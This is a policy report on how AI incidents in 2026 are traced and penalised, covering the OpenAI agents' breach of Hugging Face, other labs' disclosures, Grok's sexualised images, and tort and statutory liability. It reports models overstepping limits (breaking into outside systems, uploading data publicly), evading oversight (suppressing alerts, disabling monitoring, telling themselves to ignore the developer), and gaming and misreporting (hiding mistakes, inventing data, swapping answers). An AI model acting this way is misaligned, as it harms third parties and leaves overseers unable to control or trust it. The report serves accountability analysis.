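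Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding more details of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. In a post on 25 July, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

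By 29 July OpenAI had brought in CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research to examine what had happened. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million.

Legal action took longer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with state law. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

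The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and by misleading the public about its precautions. He also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

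No court has ruled on these allegations, and one of them seems to conflict with OpenAI's published account. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI says it learned this from its own alert on 19 July. Either way, OpenAI found out about a week after the break-in began.

Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two companies would owe $400,000 between them, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the investigation's computing bill. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. The other remedies could matter more. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, as well as the return of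 improperly obtained money and any profits from the violations. A judge who granted the orders could end up supervising how OpenAI tests its models.

### Which pressures came before which changes

OpenAI made all its main changes before the lawsuit:

| Change | Date (2026) | What had already happened | Likeliest main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began stopping the hacking tests | 19 July | Agents had taken over an OpenAI research cluster | Security |
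| Isolated tests more strictly and monitored more of them | From late July | OpenAI had named itself | Security, with publicity adding urgency |
| Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | Announced 18 August | OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might be a dangerously capable hacker | The attack and Astra together |
| Published rules for disclosing misalignment | Promised 5 September, published 16 September | Outsiders had exposed the wiki posts | Exposure |
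| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed 28 September | California had announced its investigation | Poor results in safety tests |

The dates rule out the filing itself as a cause of what OpenAI did, but the company may have acted because it feared a lawsuit. Its lawyers must have considered that possibility from the day it admitted the attack. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) also notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

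OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company began stopping its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, just after its agents gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters. No one at OpenAI connected the runs with Hugging Face until the next day, so identification did not prompt this first change.

OpenAI's response was still much bigger than the one two weeks earlier. In early July it had rebuilt the hijacked package server and quickly resumed testing. After 20 July it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. Knowing there was an outside victim probably contributed to the bigger response. But the second internal break-in was also more serious, and by then the people in charge understood that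 the agents were working together.

The monitoring requires more resources than any other lasting change for which OpenAI has given an estimate. Software must now check the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

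OpenAI already had this kind of monitoring in July and used it on many training runs, but not on the tests that went wrong. It later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The incident seems to have persuaded OpenAI to adopt a precaution it already knew how to take, which is what a deterrence theorist would hope for. But a company whose own network had just been hacked might have done the same in secret. The new monitoring also did not fully solve the problem. According to the Associated Press, Bonta points out in the complaint that OpenAI disclosed in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

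### The pause and the shelved model

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Astra had played no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI might therefore have delayed Astra's release even if nobody had traced the agents.

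OpenAI also had commercial reasons both for and against a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors dislike delays, but they dislike a public disaster more. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Anthropic had also admitted to break-ins by its models, yet it said on 14 August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so being identified evidently doesn't force a developer to stop training.

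The slowdown was fairly short for customers. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by two more models, Sol and Luna. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

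Those faults resemble the ones behind the Hugging Face attack, and releasing a model that repeated them after that summer would have been very embarrassing. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have released the same model a year earlier. OpenAI also lost less by shelving it than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had only just gone on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

### Over 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

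Identification explains the disclosure rules better than it explains the other changes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, the day after outside researchers exposed the wiki posts, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI had not published a framework during the six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, although it was already under heavy pressure to be open.

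The framework came out on 16 September with reports on six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 summaries of this kind.
- GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data during training.
- A model looked for other people's access keys on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
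- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training tasks used OpenAI's package server to swap answers.
- Agents that had instructions to use only local files put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it.

The oldest of these dated from the previous October, about eleven months earlier. Any employee can now flag a case. OpenAI says it will publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, which generally involve third parties, go on a slower track, and legal or security obligations can delay the details further. Outsiders have most reason to care about these cases, because someone outside OpenAI may have been harmed. OpenAI also decides which track a case goes on, so the short deadlines do little to stop it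 from delaying the disclosure of an embarrassing one.

Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. That is true of disclosure to the public, but The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Those reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish them.

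California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, or about a third if both figures are right and count the same kind of event. The undisclosed incidents could include minor cases, cases still under investigation and cases OpenAI preferred to hide, but neither side has published a list that would show which are which. "Lost control" may also cover anything from an agent leaving itself a forbidden note to an agent breaking into another company.

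The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. It says the company answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and worked constructively with the attorney general. It complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

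Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI told the public far more about the Hugging Face attack than companies normally reveal about their own failures. This does not answer the complaint about the other incidents, because a company can publish a long report on one event and still withhold documents about 50 more. The claim of unfair treatment has some basis, since other laboratories' models also broke into real systems. But those laboratories had admitted to far fewer cases, and OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to keep them off the internet, whereas Anthropic's had been connected to it by mistake.

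### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's admission led to a series of others. It prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported the three break-ins it had found. The models were attempting hacking exercises run with Irregular, a testing company. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The victims had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about them. Its disclosure is therefore the best evidence that one company's honesty encouraged another's.

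On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, including submitting malicious code to a real software project. The institute is a government body with no model to sell, so it risked less by reporting the incident than a developer would.

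Meta's case is more ambiguous, because the company may have volunteered the news or may have known that the story was coming. A letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) refers to a 5 August disclosure in which Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation. Fortune credits The Information with first reporting the incident on 6 August and says Meta then confirmed it. Meta's model had also reached the internet during a test by Irregular, and once Anthropic had named Irregular, reporters had an obvious company to investigate. In the letter, sent on 7 August, the senator questioned Meta's safeguards, so admitting the incident brought prompt criticism.

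In another disclosure, on 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police had little reason to trace a message they had dismissed, so tracing it to Claude depended on Anthropic finding and reporting it, which took two months. The police called that delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

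### Honesty now, silence later?

These cases support the view that exposing one developer's incident leads others to disclose theirs, at least for a while. Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, two rivals and a government institute had reported incidents of their own. OpenAI's case made such admissions look normal and showed other developers where to search. It also made concealment riskier, because reporters and volunteers were now looking for more incidents.

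But all of this happened before California sued. The lawsuit uses OpenAI's own statements against it, including its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and its private admission of more than 80 incidents. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count incidents. But the suit also targets the alleged secrecy, so the lawyer would have to consider what happens if the incidents become public anyway.

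Suppose admitting an incident costs a company L, and hiding it costs nothing unless outsiders find out, which happens with probability q. If they do, the company pays L plus an extra penalty K for the concealment. Admitting is cheaper when

q(L + K) > L.

If outsiders discover one in three hidden incidents, the additional penalty for hiding one (K) has to be more than twice the penalty for the incident itself (L). If L is $10 million, K would need to exceed $20 million. Raising L makes companies more careful, but unless K rises with it, they also gain more by hiding incidents.

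That favours heavier penalties for concealment and a legal duty to keep records, so that a company can't avoid liability by never investigating. California's suit combines both kinds of accusation, and its effect on other laboratories will depend partly on which accusation succeeds. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, so it was too soon to see whether disclosures had slowed. Even a drop in disclosures would be hard to interpret, because better isolation should also mean fewer incidents.

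### Grok's images of real people

In the Grok case, tracing the harm to a model and developer was almost no problem. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women with requests for Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results under its own name, and xAI was publicly known to have built it. xAI also owned X, so the developer, deployer and publisher were in effect the same company. The users who requested the images were often identifiable too, at least by their account names.

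The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. The New York Times estimated, more conservatively, that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The total was therefore probably in the millions, but neither estimate measures how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented.

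The restrictions came in the middle of a rush of government action:

| Date (2026) | Governments | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | | Limit image requests to Grok's public account to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Announce that Grok's public account will no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, and that they will block such images where they are illegal |
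| 16 January | California demands that xAI stop producing and distributing the illegal images | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

xAI kept producing the images for nearly two weeks after it was publicly known as the source. Its first restriction was weak because paying customers could carry on and other people could still use Grok's separate app. xAI imposed a stronger restriction after two countries had cut off access, on the same day that California announced its investigation. The timing doesn't prove that regulators caused the change, because public anger was also growing and advertisers and app stores could have hurt the business.

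xAI promised to block these images only in places where they were illegal, even though it was equally identifiable everywhere. The likelihood of a penalty explains that limit much better than shame does, because a company acting mainly out of shame could have blocked the images everywhere.

Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked. Its reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and of one another and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, much of that drop could be chance. By then, Grok's public account had largely stopped posting such images, which regulators and victims could easily see, but the chatbot still made them in private.

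## How courts and statutes turn an identified source into a cost

An injured person who knows which model was involved still has to win a claim against someone. In the United States, such claims usually fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which judges have mostly developed case by case. Under its most general rule, negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused an injury of a kind that courts compensate. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove causation and injury.

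### A fraud with four possible payers

In this hypothetical case, a developer publishes an open-weight model. A programmer retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests and uploads the altered version. A hosting company sells access to it as a chatbot, and a fraudster uses the chatbot to pose as a pharmacist and sell fake heart pills. One customer replaces his real medicine with the fake pills and has a heart attack, which costs him $300,000 in medical bills and lost wages. Another customer loses only the $900 she paid.

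The fraudster owes both customers for all their losses, because he deceived them on purpose. But the police may never find him, so the customers will seek compensation from the other three.

**Duty.** People and companies must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they foreseeably put at risk, including strangers, as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains. However, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) notes that a defendant usually has no duty to stop somebody else from doing harm, unless it had a special relationship with them or increased the danger. States have disagreed about whether gun makers can be liable for shootings, and they may well disagree about AI developers too. In a 2008 case over the anthrax letters, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that whoever holds anthrax must guard it against theft and criminal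 misuse. That ruling would help the victims of a stolen model more than these customers, because this developer gave its weights away deliberately.

**Breach.** The customers would have a different complaint about each party:

| Party | Possible carelessness | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Published the weights without testing how easily someone could remove the refusals | Open release helps many honest users, and other developers do the same |
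| Programmer | Removed the refusals and offered the result to everyone | Security researchers need unrestricted models |
| Host | Sold access without checking customers or acting on complaints | It could not read every conversation |

Choi writes that following industry practice helps a defendant but isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be too careless. The programmer and the host have the weaker defenses on this point.

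**Causation.** The customer with the heart attack must show that the carelessness made a difference, not just that the model was involved. Even if the developer had withheld its weights, the fraudster might have used one of the thousands of other "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement makes negligence claims against AI developers too hard to win. Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that courts often relax it when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who was discovered missing more than five hours after he was last seen. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

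The developer could also argue that it couldn't foresee the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies' own public warnings about misuse weaken that defence. Choi thinks the defence is stronger when someone else has retrained the model, but removing a model's refusals is now so common that a court might consider it foreseeable too.

**Injury.** A negligence claim by the customer who lost $900 would probably fail at this step, whoever she sued. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, although they compensate lost wages that follow from a bodily injury. This gap is serious because most frauds take only money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover financial harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

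Under strict liability, the man with the heart attack would not have to prove breach, but his case would have to fit one of the doctrine's categories. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives. They rarely add new activities, and they usually stop applying it once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. Product liability is more promising. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot from Character Technologies as a product. However, product liability covers only what a business sells or distributes, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the situations it may not cover. It also would not cover a model that a company never released, such as the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, though negligence would still apply.

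The host is the most likely to pay because it sold the altered model and has a business address. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame on the fraudster, 30% on the host and 10% on the programmer. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the customer would collect $90,000 from the host. In a state where each is liable for the whole amount, the host would pay $300,000 and could try to recover $210,000 from the fraudster and the programmer, though it may never find them. The developer may well pay nothing, but it would have been in the host's position if it had hosted the model itself.

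### When nobody can tell which model it was

Courts have sometimes let claimants win without proving who injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, so each shooter was liable unless he could prove the shot was not his.

The same reasoning could apply if the host's surviving records showed that it had forwarded the fraudster's requests to one of two outside models, but not which one. A fingerprint test that narrows the candidates to two could therefore be enough for the customer to win, but only if the customer also proves that both providers were careless.

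*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It caused cancer in some of their daughters years later, when few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. About 200 companies had sold the drug, so the one responsible might not have been in court, and the judges would not apply *Summers* unchanged. They held that if a claimant sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would owe damages in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

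Suppose the customer with the heart attack sues three model providers with 50%, 30% and 10% of the market. Smaller companies that he doesn't sue have the other 10%. Under California's version of the rule, the three providers don't have to pay for that 10%, so he collects $270,000 of his $300,000.

DES was made to the same formula whoever sold it, so a company's share of sales was a fair guide to its share of the harm. AI models differ in how readily they help a fraudster. If models A and B comply with 1% of fraudulent requests and C complies with 10%, and fraudsters try them in proportion to their market shares, the two ways of dividing the $270,000 look like this:

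| Provider | Market share | Payment by market share | Payment by likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| B | 30% | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| C | 10% | $30,000 | $150,000 |

The most careless provider would pay a fifth of what it should, and A would pay double. C would also save very little by improving its safeguards, because its liability depends on its sales. A court could adjust for compliance rates, but these change with every update and with the instructions a deployer gives the model. The court would also need to define the market. For open-weight models it would have only download counts, which are a poor measure of use. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in 2001, partly because guns are not interchangeable, and AI providers would cite that decision.

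The rule does reward good records. If B's logs prove that it never handled the fraudster's requests, B saves $90,000.

### Four laws and how far they have got

**AB 316**, in force in California since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people were at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow and says some developers had tried the defence. Choi had already judged it unlikely to work, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had responded to a claim about its model's dangerous misbehaviour by arguing that the misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. AB 316 therefore probably bars an argument that most courts would have rejected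 anyway. It would not help in the pill fraud, where a person directed the model throughout.

**The EU's Product Liability Directive** could change more. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the rules of 1985. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that its maker was careless. The main changes concern evidence:

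- If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
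- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can also get a presumption.

These presumptions, which the company can rebut, would help the man who had the heart attack, but he would still need to know whom to sue. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability for it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This may protect the hobbyist programmer and perhaps the developer, depending on how the developer makes money from the model. The host would again be the easiest to sue. The woman who lost $900 would get nothing under the directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss.

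**SB 53**, in force in California since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It doesn't give victims a new right to sue. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that liability provisions were traded away after the technology industry lobbied against the bill.

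The definition is narrow and would not cover the heart attack. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. If nobody is hurt and the damage is smaller, as at Hugging Face, the main remaining way to qualify is if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

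Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Admitting an incident may cost a company much more than that. If reporting an incident would cost $10 million, and being caught hiding it would cost the same $10 million plus a $1 million penalty, reporting is cheaper only if outsiders would discover more than 91% of hidden incidents.

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. Three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the discussion text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The outline includes mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties, and would let states set stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their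 models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it doesn't obviously fit the pill fraud, because the fraudster intended everything the model did. Most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

Other members of Congress want to make suing easier in general. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal product liability claims, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

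### The case that lawsuits make developers more careful

Van der Merwe and colleagues see several advantages in tort law. It already applies, even if legislatures haven't agreed on safety rules. Courts can judge new kinds of accident as they arise, and companies may find it harder to influence judges and juries across 50 states than to influence one regulator. A company that must pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

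Lawsuits can also bring out information. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and studies which found that litigation deterred companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. If that holds for AI, a negligence case could deter even when the damages are modest, because claimants have to investigate and publicise what the company did wrong, which they have less reason to do under strict liability.

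This is a good argument, but its evidence comes from other industries. Several AI developers now have safeguards that look for signs of distress in users. Lawsuits like the Raines' may have encouraged these safeguards, but press coverage and worried employees could have done so too. Most strong claims settle before judgment, so courts may take years to define reasonable care for developers.

The case is weakest for people like the fraudster and the programmer, whom a court may never reach. Making the host or developer pay may improve their safeguards, but it does not penalize the person who intended the harm.

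### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion choosing among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The last two columns below add each programme's cost to the expected damages, counting at most $5 billion in damage for the developer and the full $200 billion for society.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total, strict liability | Society's expected total |
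|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a careful developer can escape liability. His numbers only partly support this. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, at an expected total cost of $50 million, over the basic one at $60 million. But if the jury demanded the comprehensive programme, which would cost $200 million, the developer would do better to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Under either rule, the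 developer would not buy the protection society needs most.

A ruinous claim can even encourage a developer to take more risks. If it expects to lose everything in court, it has little more to lose, so it may rush out a dangerous new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Reasons not to know

Liability can also discourage a company from finding out what its models do. A developer that tests for a danger can use the results to show that it was careful. But if it finds the danger and releases the model anyway, the results become evidence against it, including evidence that it knew. Ramakrishnan compares this to toxic chemicals, whose makers have often had good financial reasons not to study them. Regulators can at least require chemical companies to run tests, and he thinks the problem is worse in AI because developers have so much of the expertise about what their models can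 do.

The same incentive affects how a company releases a model. A company that publishes a model's weights instead of hosting it has no logs that could link it to a cyberattack, even though open release may make misuse more likely. Under strict liability, a victim mainly needs good evidence of the source, so the developer gains a great deal by having no logs. Under negligence it also gains, but a jury may hold the riskier release against it. Better ways to trace open-weight models would reduce this advantage.

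Neither the European directive nor SB 53 fully solves the problem of missing evidence. Under the directive, a company can't disclose logs it never kept, though a claimant may then find it easier to get a presumption. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report.

### Heavier damages, insurance and prison

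To address catastrophes that nobody could pay for, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases. If a model caused $1 million of harm in a way that could easily have caused a disaster, the court would also charge the developer for the disaster it risked. The developer would then pay while it was still solvent. But courts normally reserve punitive damages for defendants who knew of a danger and ignored it, so bigger awards could give companies a stronger reason to avoid learning about dangers.

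Ramakrishnan suggests using the extra damages to penalize ignorance. A developer that lost a case would pay more if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if it had hired no such investigators. These ideas fit the problem better than larger awards in general, but he doubts any would be enough. They apply only after a victim has traced the harm and won, and directors' fortunes are small compared with $200 billion.

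Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, and an insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from experience with cybersecurity that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent. An insurer needs data on past losses to set a fair price, and there have been no AI catastrophes. It would probably also cap its payments well below the worst-case loss, which would leave the largest risks uncovered.

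Several US senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability, which they argue would push companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the threat of prison might deter where a fine would not. But for most serious crimes prosecutors would have to show a guilty state of mind. That makes convictions unlikely after an accident, and Nagin found that the severity of punishment deters less than its certainty. Employees who feared prosecution might also keep fewer written records.

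Ramakrishnan has become less confident in lawsuits. In a 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he warned that detailed safety rules might be premature. By 2026 he was calling for laws that require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt and give independent outsiders the power to check. The United States has taken a step in that direction without new legislation from Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.
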